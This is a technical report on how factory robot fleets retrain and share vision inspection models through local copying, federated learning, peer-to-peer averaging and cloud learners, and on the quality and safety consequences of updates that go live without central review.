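# Factory robots that share updated vision models without central review

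## How factory vision systems find defects, and why their models have to change

Many factories inspect their products with cameras and neural networks. A camera mounted over a conveyor or on a robot arm photographs a part, and a trained network, called the vision model, classifies the part as, for example, "good weld" or "cracked weld". A manufacturer with many such machines often runs versions of the same model on all of them, and the machines are then called a fleet.

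A vision model that worked well in spring may work badly by autumn because materials, products and lighting change. The model then needs an update, which either replaces the numbers inside it or adjusts them. Usually, the machines send images to a central team, which trains a new model and approves it for the whole fleet. This approval is called central review, and it is given before the model goes live by people responsible for every machine. Machines can also retrain on site and share the result with one another. Images then don't need to leave the plant, and the update may go live without central review.

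People often confuse three separate questions: where the images go, where models are trained or merged, and who decides whether a new model goes live. For example, a plant can keep every image on its own premises and still submit each new model to a central team for approval.

Much of the evidence on these systems comes from trials. *Machine Learning-Powered Vision for Robotic Inspection in Manufacturing* (Patrashko and Gurau, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and classified 77% of implementations as prototype or pilot scale.

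### One part through a station

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a Bosch station that inspects fuel injector needles in series production. A motor turns each needle through a full circle in 18 steps of 20 degrees. At each step, one camera photographs the seat (the end that forms the seal) and another photographs the shaft. This produces 36 images per needle, each 1280 by 1024 pixels.

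The seat images go to a model that outlines each suspected defect, names its type and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops every detection that scores below 0.50. A second model sorts each shaft image into "Rotation OK" or "Rotation Bad", and three bad images are enough to reject the needle.

The remaining seat detections then go through ten fixed rules taken from Bosch's existing quality standards. For example, a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels on the lower part of the seat is acceptable unless the image shows more than five such marks. If any defect remains in any view after the rules are applied, the station rejects the needle.

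In some systems, the vision model's output directs the robot's movement. Patrashko and Gurau describe arms that carry the camera and adapt their path to each part, for example to scan along an irregular feature. Changing the model then changes how the arm moves, which can matter for the safety functions that protect people nearby.

### Weights, training and labels

A vision model is a long calculation on pixel values, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation. In a convolutional network, the common design, early layers respond to edges and textures, later layers respond to more complex patterns, and the last layers use those patterns to assign a class such as "crack".

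Training sets the network's weights. People first label each image in a collection with what it shows. The training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. For the seat model, annotators outlined defects by hand on 2,621 images in eight categories. About 80% of the images went to training, and the rest to choosing between versions of the model and to a final test.

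Defects are rare in a well-run factory, so there are few labeled examples for training a model to find them. Bosch had 1,099 images of delamination but only 27 of a fault called "grinding at neck". On the final test images, the seat model found only 37% of the marked defects. A station's performance can differ greatly from its model's test score, however. The complete station caught all 104 defective needles in a separate trial of 380, since a defect that glare hides in one view may show clearly in the next.

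### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A station can miss a defect, passing a defective part as good, or make a false reject, marking a good part as defective. Missed defects usually cost more because they surface later, in a finished product or with a customer. False rejects waste time, create scrap, and wear down operators' trust.

Suppose the model gives each part a defect score *s*, and the station rejects the part when *s* is at least some threshold *τ*. The missed-defect rate is the share of defective parts with *s* below *τ*. The false-reject rate is the share of good parts with *s* at or above *τ*. Raising *τ* increases the missed-defect rate or leaves it unchanged, and reduces the false-reject rate or leaves it unchanged. Lowering *τ* does the reverse, so changing the threshold cannot reduce both rates at once.

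How many good parts a system rejects in order to catch nearly all defects depends on the product. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) measured the share of good parts that each of eight methods would pass when set to miss 2% of defects. On one collection of images, the best method passed 82.8%. On VAD, a collection with more than 20 types of real production defect, the best passed only 27.6%, so almost three-quarters of good parts would have gone to a human inspector or been scrapped. Some factories may need a stricter limit on missed defects. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) studied a model that screens the alarms of a circuit-board inspection machine. Their target was to let through at most 1% of true defects while sparing inspectors at least 40% of false alarms.

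Reducing both errors takes a better model or more information, and Bosch added information. In the trial, the station rejected 159 of the 276 good needles (57.6%) when it used the raw detections alone. Adding the ten rules cut that to 30 (10.9%), and the station still caught every defective needle. The weights and the threshold were the same in both runs.

Researchers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance. It is easy to mistake for accuracy, as *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) does when it turns an AUROC of 99.6% into 200 wrong verdicts a day on 50,000 images. The number of errors depends on where the factory sets the threshold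 and how many of the parts are defective.

### Learning defects, or learning good parts

The Bosch models learned from labelled defects. Such a model can identify the type of defect, which helps whoever has to fix the process, but it needs examples of each type. The other approach is to train a model only on good parts and flag any part that differs from them. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) argues for this approach because nearly everything a factory makes is free of defects, so good images are plentiful, and because the results depend less on which defects were collected.

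PatchCore is a widely used method of this kind. In the version that Abbas and colleagues built, a ready-made network divides each image into 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. The system stores a small sample of the patches from good parts in a "memory bank". When a new image arrives, the system measures how far each patch lies from its nine nearest neighbours in the bank, and the largest of those distances becomes the score for the whole image. Setting the threshold doesn't require examples of defects either. Abbas and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of the scores of good training images, so about a tenth of those images would themselves count as defective. Other teams choose a stricter percentile. The bank has much the same function as the weights in other models, and changing it also changes which parts the system classes as defective.

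Training on many labelled defects may improve results only slightly. On VAD, Baitieva and colleagues trained two methods with 1,000 defective images and reached AUROCs of 88.6% and 89.0%, against 88.0% for PatchCore, which was trained without any. This evidence covers only two methods and one product. The weakness of learning from good parts is that a harmless change in the product also looks like a departure from them.

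### Drift and new kinds of defect

Drift is a change in parts, lighting or cameras that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. Its causes are mostly ordinary. Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, list worn tools, new material batches and seasonal light. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) reports that yarn lots and dye batches change what counts as normal in a carpet factory. Piovano (2026) describes how dirty windows and condensation affect cameras near ovens. Product variety adds to drift. BMW's Regensburg plant finishes a car every 57 seconds in thousands of configurations, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *AI Quality Vision*.

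The measured drop in performance varies widely. When Baitieva and colleagues added artificial noise, blur, shadows and shifts of perspective to test images, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another method's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than chance. Real changes of light, background and camera angle in photographs of aero-engine blades did less harm to most methods. The best one fell from 84.8% to 81.8%, though another fell from 72.7% to 55.6%.

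The measured effect of lighting alone also varies widely. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mixed lighting cut one method's score for locating defects by 51.1%. On the same family of images, *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found that underexposure lowered a different detector's AUROC by 2.6 to 4.0 points and that overexposure had little effect. Each factory therefore has to measure its own drift rather than rely on a general figure.

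Retraining doesn't fix every problem. Weatherly and Lin distorted images of magnetic tiles in ten steps of growing severity and let six methods adapt at each step. The best method held an average AUROC of 92.8% under colour changes, but all six ended up near 50% under rotation and changes of perspective. If a camera bracket has slipped, someone should probably straighten it before changing the model.

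These are mostly experiments on stored images. *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality* reports a case from a moulding process, though its model predicted the weight of each product and did not look for defects. Without retraining, the model's typical error more than doubled, from 0.0365 over mouldings 101 to 236 to 0.0771 over mouldings 365 to 400. Models retrained along the way stayed closer to the true weights.

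When a new kind of defect appears, the good parts may look exactly as before, but the model has no category for the fault. *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (He, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a new training cycle every one to two months at EcoFlow, a company that inspects solar panels, mainly because new defect categories appear or a periodic refresh is due.

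Either problem is hard to notice because nobody reports which verdicts were wrong. Operators instead monitor indirect signals, such as statistics on the incoming images, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these track real losses of accuracy only weakly. A sudden jump in the share of flagged parts is a useful warning of drift, but that share won't rise if the model passes parts with a new kind of crack as good.

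### The central route, and why factories look for another

In the usual remedy, the station sends images to a central team, people who know the product label them, and engineers train a new model, test it on images kept out of the training, and release it to the machines. EcoFlow works similarly. Experts label a sample of production images, and a new model goes live only if it beats the current one on a fixed test set. Although the title calls the system "self-evolving", it still relies on human labels to judge which model is better. Many companies have no settled routine for updating their models. Fraunhofer's *Monitoring & Retraining of AI in Production* (2026) observes that most efforts stop after the first release.

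Delay is the most common complaint. Abbas and colleagues say a correction takes "weeks to months" in regulated factories. They give no measurements, but their explanation is plausible: the quality engineers who see the errors every day can't retrain the model, so they depend on machine-learning engineers who don't see the errors. Weatherly and Lin adapted a detector to a new product in under 30 seconds on a small computer of the kind used beside production lines. That time covers only the computation, and collecting the images, checking them and testing the result still take as long as before.

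Bandwidth matters for stations that take many pictures. At one byte per pixel, the 36 images of a single Bosch needle total about 47 megabytes before compression, so a station that photographed 2,000 parts a day this way would produce about 94 gigabytes daily. It wouldn't need to send every image, but a filter that forwards only suspicious images would omit the ones a central team needs most, which show defects the model passed.

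Confidentiality is another concern, because pictures of defective products show what goes wrong in a factory and sometimes what a customer's part looks like. The semiconductor images used in *Deep learning based load station inspection for smart manufacturing with limited data*, for example, are not public because of agreements with the industrial partner.

Unreliable connections are a reason to both run and train vision models close to the production line, though a factory can do one without the other. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) recommends processing near the inspection system because inspection results must keep pace with production. A station can do this with a model trained by a distant team. But if the connection is down when the model needs to change, the station has to keep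 using the old one.

Concerns about confidentiality and bandwidth affect where images go, but they aren't reasons not to have someone approve the finished model, which is much smaller to send. Only the complaint about delay applies directly to approval.

### An invented fleet: twelve robots and a new crack

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A car-seat maker has twelve robots in three plants. Each robot inspects 2,000 welds a day using the same vision model, trained on labelled defects. One weld in 200 is defective, and the model misses 2% of the defects. Then a new kind of crack appears on 6 more welds a day at one robot, and the model detects none of them.

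| Per day | Whole fleet | Affected robot |
|---|---|---|
| Welds inspected | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Defects before the crack | 120 | 10 |
| Missed before the crack | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Defects with the crack | 126 | 16 |
| Missed with the crack | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Share of defects missed with the crack | 6.7% | 39% |

Lowering the threshold might catch some of the cracks, if the model scores them even slightly higher than good welds. It would also reject more good welds. The fleet inspects almost 23,900 of these a day, so each extra percentage point of false rejects pulls about 239 off the line.

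Waiting for an update also lets defects through. If the plant works seven days a week, 42 cracked welds go out each week until the update arrives, or 252 in total if the central team takes six weeks. The affected robot has photographs of the crack, but the other eleven have none. If the cause is a batch of steel that all three plants buy, those robots may need the update before they have any images to learn from.

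## How robots retrain and share a model without pooling their images

In the invented fleet, only one of the twelve robots has photographs of the new crack. That robot can retrain its own model and send copies to the others. In federated learning, every robot trains on its own images and a server averages the resulting weights. In peer-to-peer averaging, the robots exchange weights and average them without a server. The fourth option, a cloud learner, is the only one that pools the images. The robots send them to a training program in a data centre, which keeps updating one model for the whole fleet.

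| Method | Where the images go | Where training and merging happen | Point that every update passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local retraining and copying | They stay on site | Training on site, no merging | None, unless the copies go through a hub |
| Federated learning | They stay on site | Training on site, merging on a server | The server |
| Peer-to-peer averaging | They stay on site | Both on the robots | None |
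| Cloud learner | To the cloud | Both in the cloud | The cloud learner |

Any of these methods can be used with or without central review, but review is easier to add when every update passes through a single point. With peer-to-peer averaging, each plant or robot would have to check updates itself.

### Retraining on one robot and copying the result

Local retraining starts with labelling images, which is often the hard part. The current model passes every cracked weld, so if the robot used its own verdicts as labels, it would train on photographs of cracks marked "good weld" and entrench the mistake. The correct labels have to come from someone who looks at the welds or from a later test that shows which ones are weak. Retraining without a central team therefore still takes people, although they can be the inspectors on the line.

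A computer near the robot then continues the training from the current weights. Engineers usually mix older images with the new ones, because training only on new images can make the model worse at judging the old ones. The proportions matter here because the crack is rare. After a week the affected robot has 42 photographs of it and almost 14,000 of good welds. The training program can show the model the crack more often than it actually occurs, but if it does this too much, the new model will start rejecting good welds.

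When one robot retrains its model, the new weights replace its old ones, and the other robots can load the same file. Copying is simple and gives every robot the same model, but it overwrites all of a robot's previous weights, so a robot that had adapted to its own lighting loses that adaptation. The copy also includes any adjustments the retraining made to suit the first robot's camera.

How well a copied model works depends on how similar the sites are. *FedTR* (Sathiamoorthy, Huai and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from photographs of HP ink cartridges. Its models find and read the text on each label so that a station can spot label defects. The researchers simulated two plants by giving each one photographs of a different generation of cartridge. One plant had 377 photographs, mostly of whole cartridges seen from above, and the other had 400 that showed only the label.

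They scored the text-finding model with F1, which combines the share of real text areas that the model finds with the share of its reported areas that are real. A perfect score is 1. A model trained on plant 2's images scored 0.907 there but 0.147 on plant 1's images. The same kind of model, trained only on public images, had scored 0.253 on plant 1's images, so adapting it to plant 2 made it worse for plant 1. A model trained at plant 1 scored 0.692 there and 0.472 at plant 2.

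Each validation set had only about 40 images, and the two sets differed more than photographs of the same weld from twelve similar robots would. The figures are a reason for caution about copying a model between different camera set-ups, but the loss between similar robots could be much smaller.

### Federated learning

Researchers at Google introduced federated learning in 2017. It runs in rounds:

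1. The server sends the current weights to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own labelled images, usually for several passes.
3. Each site returns its new weights, or only the changes.
4. The server averages them, and the result becomes the starting point for the next round.

In the standard method, federated averaging, a site with more images counts for more. Suppose site 1 has *n*₁ training images and returns the value *w*₁ for a particular weight, site 2 has *n*₂ images and returns *w*₂, and so on. The merged value is:

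*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

If a weight is 0.8 at a plant with 300 images and 0.5 at a plant with 100, the merged value is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5) / 400 = 290 / 400 = 0.725. A plain average would give 0.65. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in the model, which may have millions. Sathiamoorthy and colleagues used the plain average, which made little difference because their two plants had almost equal numbers of images.

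Averaging the weights of two working networks can produce one that performs badly, because averaging weights is different from averaging verdicts. For example, two networks might each have one internal unit that responds to cracks and another that responds to pores, but in opposite positions. If a server averages their weights, each unit in the merged network responds weakly to both defects, and the network can no longer tell them apart. Federated averaging reduces this risk by starting all sites from the same weights in each round, which tends to keep matching units in the same positions. The longer the sites train between merges, the further their weights can move apart.

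Federated learning doesn't always save bandwidth either. A model with 25 million four-byte weights takes up 100 megabytes, so over 20 rounds each site would download and upload a total of 4 gigabytes. That is about the same amount of data as 3,000 uncompressed images of the size taken by Bosch's needle station. A site with a few hundred labelled images would send less data by sending the images, so confidentiality is a better reason than bandwidth for it to use federated learning.

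Some robots also lack the computing power to train a whole network. *Federated Split Learning for Resource-Constrained Robots in Industrial IoT* (Ni, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examines a method in which each robot runs only the first layers of the network and sends their output, called features, to a nearby server, which runs the rest. The server also averages the robots' layers. Splitting the network earlier reduces the robot's computing but can increase the amount of data it has to send. The results come from simulations.

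Ni and colleagues also discuss how long a server should wait for the robots' contributions before merging them. If it waits for every robot, one slow or disconnected machine delays the whole fleet. Merging the first few contributions avoids that delay, but the rest then arrive late and come from training that started with outdated weights.

### How averaging can dilute a new crack

Suppose detecting the new crack depends on a single weight, which is 0.2 on all twelve robots and needs to be about 0.8. (In a real network, many weights would change.) Training raises the weight to 0.8 on the affected robot but leaves it at 0.2 on the other eleven, which have no photographs of the crack. If all twelve have the same number of training images, the merged value is (0.8 + 11 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.25.

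The merged model keeps only a twelfth of the change, and it probably still misses the crack. The affected robot loads the merged model too, so it may lose an ability it gained an hour earlier.

Whether more rounds help depends on the other robots' images. If those images don't affect this weight, the other eleven robots return 0.25 unchanged in the second round, while the affected robot raises it to 0.8 again. The gap between the average and 0.8 shrinks by a twelfth each round, and after 20 rounds the weight is about 0.69. But harmless scratches at the other plants might look like the crack, and training on them might pull the weight back to 0.2 every time, in which case the average would be 0.25 after every round.

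Weighting by the number of images doesn't solve this, because the formula counts an image of the new crack the same as an image of another good weld. Engineers could give the affected robot a larger share by hand, but they would first have to know that its update was unusual because of a new defect and not a dirty lens. They can't tell which from the model's weights alone.

In the ink cartridge experiment, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues ran federated training for 20 rounds, with five passes through the images in each round. They compared it with 100 passes of separate training at each plant and 100 passes of training on the pooled images. The federated run has two scores per plant because they tried two designs of text detector in it.

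| Training of the text-finding model | F1 on plant 1's images | F1 on plant 2's images |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant separately | 0.692 | 0.907 |
| Both plants, images pooled | 0.686 | 0.715 |
| Both plants, federated | 0.653 and 0.651 | 0.719 and 0.711 |

Joining made Plant 2's results much worse, but pooling the images made them worse by almost the same amount. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from using one model for two very different sets of images, rather than from the averaging. A central team with access to every photograph would have faced the same problem.

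Federated learning did better when the simulated plants had similar images. Sathiamoorthy and colleagues split the first set among three plants. A model trained only on one plant's 100 images scored 0.686, a model trained on the pooled images scored 0.701, and the federated models scored 0.718 and 0.726. They attribute the small lead over pooled training to the similarity of the images. Federated learning thus helped most where each plant had too few images and the plants' images were similar. The twelve welding robots fit this description fairly well, except for the crack.

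A plant where sharing lowers accuracy can train the merged model further on its own images. This recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the plant's robots then no longer run the same model as robots at other plants.

Averaging doesn't suit every vision model. PatchCore, for example, relies on a memory bank and has no weights that change from site to site. Two plants could combine their banks by keeping every entry. The added entries could bring a new patch closer to its nearest neighbours but never move it further away, so every part's defect score would fall or stay the same. At an unchanged threshold, the plants would make fewer false rejects, but they could miss more defects, because a mark that is normal in one plant might be a fault in the other.

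### A trial on circuit boards

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, applied federated averaging to images from a circuit-board production line. Cameras on the line photograph components that workers install by hand, and the model classifies each component as correctly assembled or missing. Five participants, called clients, trained a small convolutional network on a total of 672 images, an average of 134 each.

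The trial was about payment for companies that contribute to a shared model. They may want a reward, but a server without test images can't easily measure what each contribution is worth. Witt and colleagues reduce each client's update to a list of signs that record whether each weight went up or down. The server then compares two clients at a time. A client gains a point if its sign matches the other client's sign for the same weight, and loses a point if their signs match for a pair of unrelated weights. The deduction removes the reward for agreeing by chance. For example, a client that reports "up" for every weight gains and loses points equally often, so on average it earns nothing.

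In the trial, one client with a low-quality contribution received a smaller reward than the other four, whose rewards were similar. The body of the paper reports only these rewards as results, not the share of missing components that the merged model caught. The trial is therefore evidence that federated averaging can run on images from a working line, but not that the merged model is good at finding missing components.

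A rule that rewards agreement could also give a low score to the fleet's most useful update when a new defect appears. If only one robot has photographs of a new kind of crack, for example, its update would differ from the others in the weights that matter for detecting that crack.

### Peer-to-peer averaging

Robots can also average their weights in pairs whenever two of them have a connection. Sharing then no longer depends on a server that could fail, and no single merged model ever exists.

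For example, three robots, A, B and C, might have values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for the same weight. A and B connect first and average their values, so both now have 0.5. Then B and C connect and average 0.5 and 0.2 to get 0.35.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After A and B average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After B and C average | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A now runs a different model from B and C, although all three took part in sharing. The result also depends on the order of the exchanges. If B and C had connected first, neither would have changed, since both had 0.2. An exchange between A and B would then have left A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.2.

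If the robots stop training and keep averaging, the differences shrink. Another exchange between A and B gives both 0.425, and one more between B and C gives both 0.3875. All three values approach 0.4, the average of the starting values. A broken connection can change that result. If A stores the new value of 0.5 but B loses contact before storing it, the three values become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and further exchanges move them towards 0.3.

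In networks whose members reach agreement by exchanging values, denser connections can speed up agreement but also make the process less tolerant of delays. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots that work in groups, cites this result from Olfati-Saber and Murray.

In a working fleet, the robots would probably keep training between exchanges and might never reach the same weights, so twelve robots could be running twelve different models. Testing the model on robot B would not show how robot A performs, and a record that the fleet received an update on Tuesday would not show which weights any one robot had. If an inspector later wanted to know why robot A had passed a cracked weld, the plant would need a stored copy of A's weights from that day.

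### What shared weights can reveal about images

Training changes a model's weights in ways that depend on the images, and in simple cases someone who receives the changes can calculate an image exactly. Sathiamoorthy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that federated learning "guarantees dataset security" because the images don't leave the plant.

In a simple example, a model with a single unit receives an image with two pixels, whose brightness values are 0.9 and 0.2. The unit multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results, and then adds another number called the bias. One training step on this image changes the bias by some amount and each weight by that amount multiplied by its pixel's brightness. If the bias changes by −0.05, the weights change by −0.045 and −0.010. Anyone who has these three numbers can divide each weight's change by the bias's change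 to recover the brightness values, 0.9 and 0.2.

Real updates are harder to decode because they usually combine many images and training steps, and each weight in a convolutional network applies to many parts of the picture. An attacker can still look for an image that would have produced a similar update, by starting with random pixels and adjusting them until the calculated changes match the real ones. This is easiest when an update comes from very few images, so a robot that trains on six photographs of a new crack and sends the result the same evening is more exposed than one that waits for several hundred images.

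An update can also reveal facts about a plant without revealing its images. If a plant adds an output category for a new type of crack, every recipient learns that the plant has been making parts with that crack. For a supplier, this may be more sensitive than the images.

Other shared data can be closer to the original images than weights are. In split learning, a robot sends features computed from one image at a time, and features from early layers closely follow the part's edges and textures. A PatchCore memory bank contains features of individual patches from real photographs. A rule that only forbids sending image files would permit both.

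One common way to protect privacy is to add random noise to each site's updates, but the noise may hide the small changes that come from a rare defect. Another is to encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, but this makes it harder to identify a site that sends faulty updates.

### Cloud learners that receive the robots' data

Two systems from 2026 show how quickly a fleet can share a model when the data do leave the robots. Both train movement policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, so their success rates don't indicate how well a similar system would find defects. An inspection fleet could still distribute its model weights in much the same way.

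*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) connected ten two-armed robots to a cloud learner. The robots restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Each robot records its attempts at a task and uploads each recording when the attempt ends. A person can take over when a robot is about to fail, and the learner also trains on these corrections. It mixes new recordings with older demonstrations and keeps the share of new ones between 20% and 80% for each task.

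It publishes new weights every 25 training steps. The robots fetch them as a file of about 780 megabytes within seconds to tens of seconds, and switch to them between attempts. Pan and colleagues call this a safe moment to switch, but their stated reason is that a change during an attempt would corrupt the recording. The paper and its appendices describe no test or approval of the new weights before the robots use them.

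After three hours of training, the robots succeeded in 94% of restocking attempts, 96% of laundry attempts and 98% of box attempts. In a separate comparison, Pan and colleagues started from a weaker model that succeeded about 57% of the time. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate to 61%, while three hours of training on the robots' own attempts, with human corrections, raised it to 80%.

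*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, with up to 96 robots at one site, and calls the approach Collective Experience Learning. The robots send camera images to cloud servers, which calculate the next movements and send them back, so the robots don't store the policy themselves. The training program gives the servers new weights every 500 steps, so a change on six machines in a data centre can alter the behaviour of 96 robots. Each reply identifies the policy version that produced it, which gives operators a record that peer-to-peer averaging doesn't create by itself.

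Staff marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for safety problems. They did not judge new versions of the policy. As with SOP, the paper and its appendices describe no test or approval before new weights go into use.

The hardest task was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. Yu and colleagues trained the same starting policy with fleets of different sizes and tested each resulting policy in 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no data.

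| Robots that contributed data | Success at phone packaging |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

For a plant with twelve robots, the results for small fleets matter more than the impressive rise from 79.2% to 98.3%. With four or eight robots, a day of training made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to learn from. They found the decline by testing the policies after training. Nothing in the update process would have prevented it, so a fleet that loaded every update without such a test could have gone from failing on 21% of attempts to failing on 29%.

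Updating more often didn't always help. With 16 robots, sending out new weights every 500 steps led to 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500 steps.

The experiments are also relevant to copying a model from one robot to the rest. In an earlier stage of training, people corrected the robots' movements. On a task that involved fixing screws into a stool, the policy succeeded 63.3% of the time before this stage. Training on corrections from a single robot reduced that to 1.7% on the two test robots, while corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0%. Yu and colleagues think the policy trained on a single robot's corrections may have fitted one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Inspection models may be less fragile, since misjudging one weld doesn't affect the next, whereas a small error in a movement can ruin the rest of the task.

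Having all the recordings in one place helped with rare problems. After a failure, the training program took a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the end of the recording, searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and trained on those moments more often. Without this search, success with 16 robots fell from 86.7% to 64.2%. A federated server can't search this way because it has no images. Each site could search its own images, but the welding robots without photographs of the crack would find nothing.

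In the 96-robot run, a robot or group of robots developed a fault every 22 minutes on average, and attempts varied in length. Yu and colleagues replayed the log under a rule that made every update wait for one attempt from each robot, and found that the fleet would have completed only 33% as many attempts. An inspection robot can keep working while a server waits for the others, so a federated fleet would lose less production, but the slowest site would still set the pace of its updates.

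### Unreviewed sharing in factories

None of these systems is a documented case of factory robots passing retrained inspection models to each other without human approval. SOP and Collective Experience Learning come closest in how they release updates, but both collect the robots' data centrally, train movement policies rather than inspection models, and were run as research projects with staff present.

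The two federated experiments are closer in subject. Sathiamoorthy and colleagues say that a factory now uses their work for automated inspection, but they give no details, so it is unclear whether anyone checks a merged model before release. Witt and colleagues used images from a real production line, but the main account of their trial doesn't cover release either. EcoFlow, the solar-panel company, does test each new model before release.

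The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a hypothetical scenario that resembles unreviewed sharing. Humanoid robots in a car factory receive new skills between shifts. One robot finds a wrist position that reliably fits a difficult clip, and a "validated correction" then becomes part of the whole fleet's policy. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify who validates it. They list the spread of unsafe knowledge among the risks of connecting robots.

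A plant could combine existing techniques by running federated averaging on its own images, as in the circuit-board trial, and letting each robot load the merged weights between parts, much as SOP's robots load theirs between attempts. Companies have little reason to publish how they release their inspection models, so a plant could already be doing this without outsiders knowing.

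## When a change to a vision model affects safety

Whether an unreviewed update can hurt someone depends on how the robot uses the model's output. A robot may use it to reject a weld, steer an arm, or stop the arm when a person comes close. Only stopping the arm is a safety function in the usual sense, but the other two uses can also lead to injuries.

### What counts as a safety function

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function in Article 3(4). A safety function serves a protective measure that eliminates a risk or, if that isn't possible, reduces it, and its failure could increase that risk. Software as well as hardware can perform a safety function, since the regulation's definition of a safety component includes software. The law attaches extra duties to safety functions.

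IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, defines a safety function more narrowly, as one intended to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, "in respect of a specific hazardous event". ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), reproduces this definition. The definition suggests naming the event and the safe state as a practical check. For an arm that stops when someone comes near, the event is a person coming within reach of the moving arm, and the safe state is the arm standing still.

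### A model that inspects seat welds

In the invented fleet, a missed crack endangers passengers if the seat breaks loose in a crash, but it doesn't make the robot more dangerous to the people working around it. Article 3(4) is more naturally read as covering only risks that come from the machine, because the regulation governs the design of machinery and excludes motor vehicles that fall under separate EU rules. Its wording could also cover weld inspection, since rejecting cracked welds reduces a risk to passengers. The IEC definition supports the narrower reading, because rejecting a weld doesn't put the robot in a safe state. Weld inspection is therefore quality control, even when lives depend on the weld.

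Two Toyota recalls show how serious a failure of quality control can be. One covered 54,631 Sienna minivans built between January and July 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V668* (2025), which Toyota filed with the US road-safety regulator, traces the problem to a changed setting on a supplier's welding machine. Some welds in the second-row seat rails might not have penetrated fully, so an occupied seat could lose its structural integrity in certain high-speed collisions. Toyota discovered the fault only when prototype seats with production rails failed an internal test. It knew of no warranty claims or field reports related to the fault.

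The other recall covered four RAV4s. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V256* (2026), damage to a welding robot led to missing or "cold" (poorly fused) welds on front-seat brackets. A supplier noticed missing welds during a routine inspection, and the affected production lasted four days.

Neither report mentions a vision model. The difference between four vehicles and 54,631 suggests that a check close to the line is valuable, but the faults also differed, since a missing weld is easy to see and shallow penetration is hidden inside the joint. A bad update to an inspection model could have much the same effect as the changed welding setting, letting defective seats through until someone noticed. A fence around the robot would not protect passengers from those defects.

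### A model that guides an arm

A guidance model finds a part in the image, and the robot's controller moves the arm to it. The model is used for production and isn't a protective measure. But if it misjudges where the part is, the arm moves to the wrong place, possibly towards a person.

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is broad enough to cover vision models that guide a robot but perform no safety function. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), gives vision systems as an example of the equipment in a robot system. It applies to the whole "robot application", which also includes the workpieces and the task program. A company that installs a robot therefore has to include the guidance model in its risk assessment.

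The assessment is harder for large pretrained movement policies. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) scored 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model made most of the judgements, and experts checked a sample. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. Kube and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from the whole deployed system, in a form people can audit.

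In November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers in South Korea crushed to death a man who had come to check its sensors. Police soon rejected an early report that the robot had apparently identified the man as a box (The Korea Times, 2023, citing the Yonhap news agency). In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), one officer described a simple machine without advanced AI, and another said that the man had approached with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the sensors.

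If the police were right, the sensors correctly detected a box and the arm moved as designed with a man in its path. The accident shows that a robot can find parts well and still be dangerous, because finding parts and protecting people are separate tasks. It provides no evidence about trained vision models, and police were still investigating possible defects and human error.

### How conventional protection works

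Conventional protective devices work without identifying what they detect. A light curtain, for example, is a row of infrared beams across an opening. The robot stops when anything blocks a beam, whether a hand or a box.

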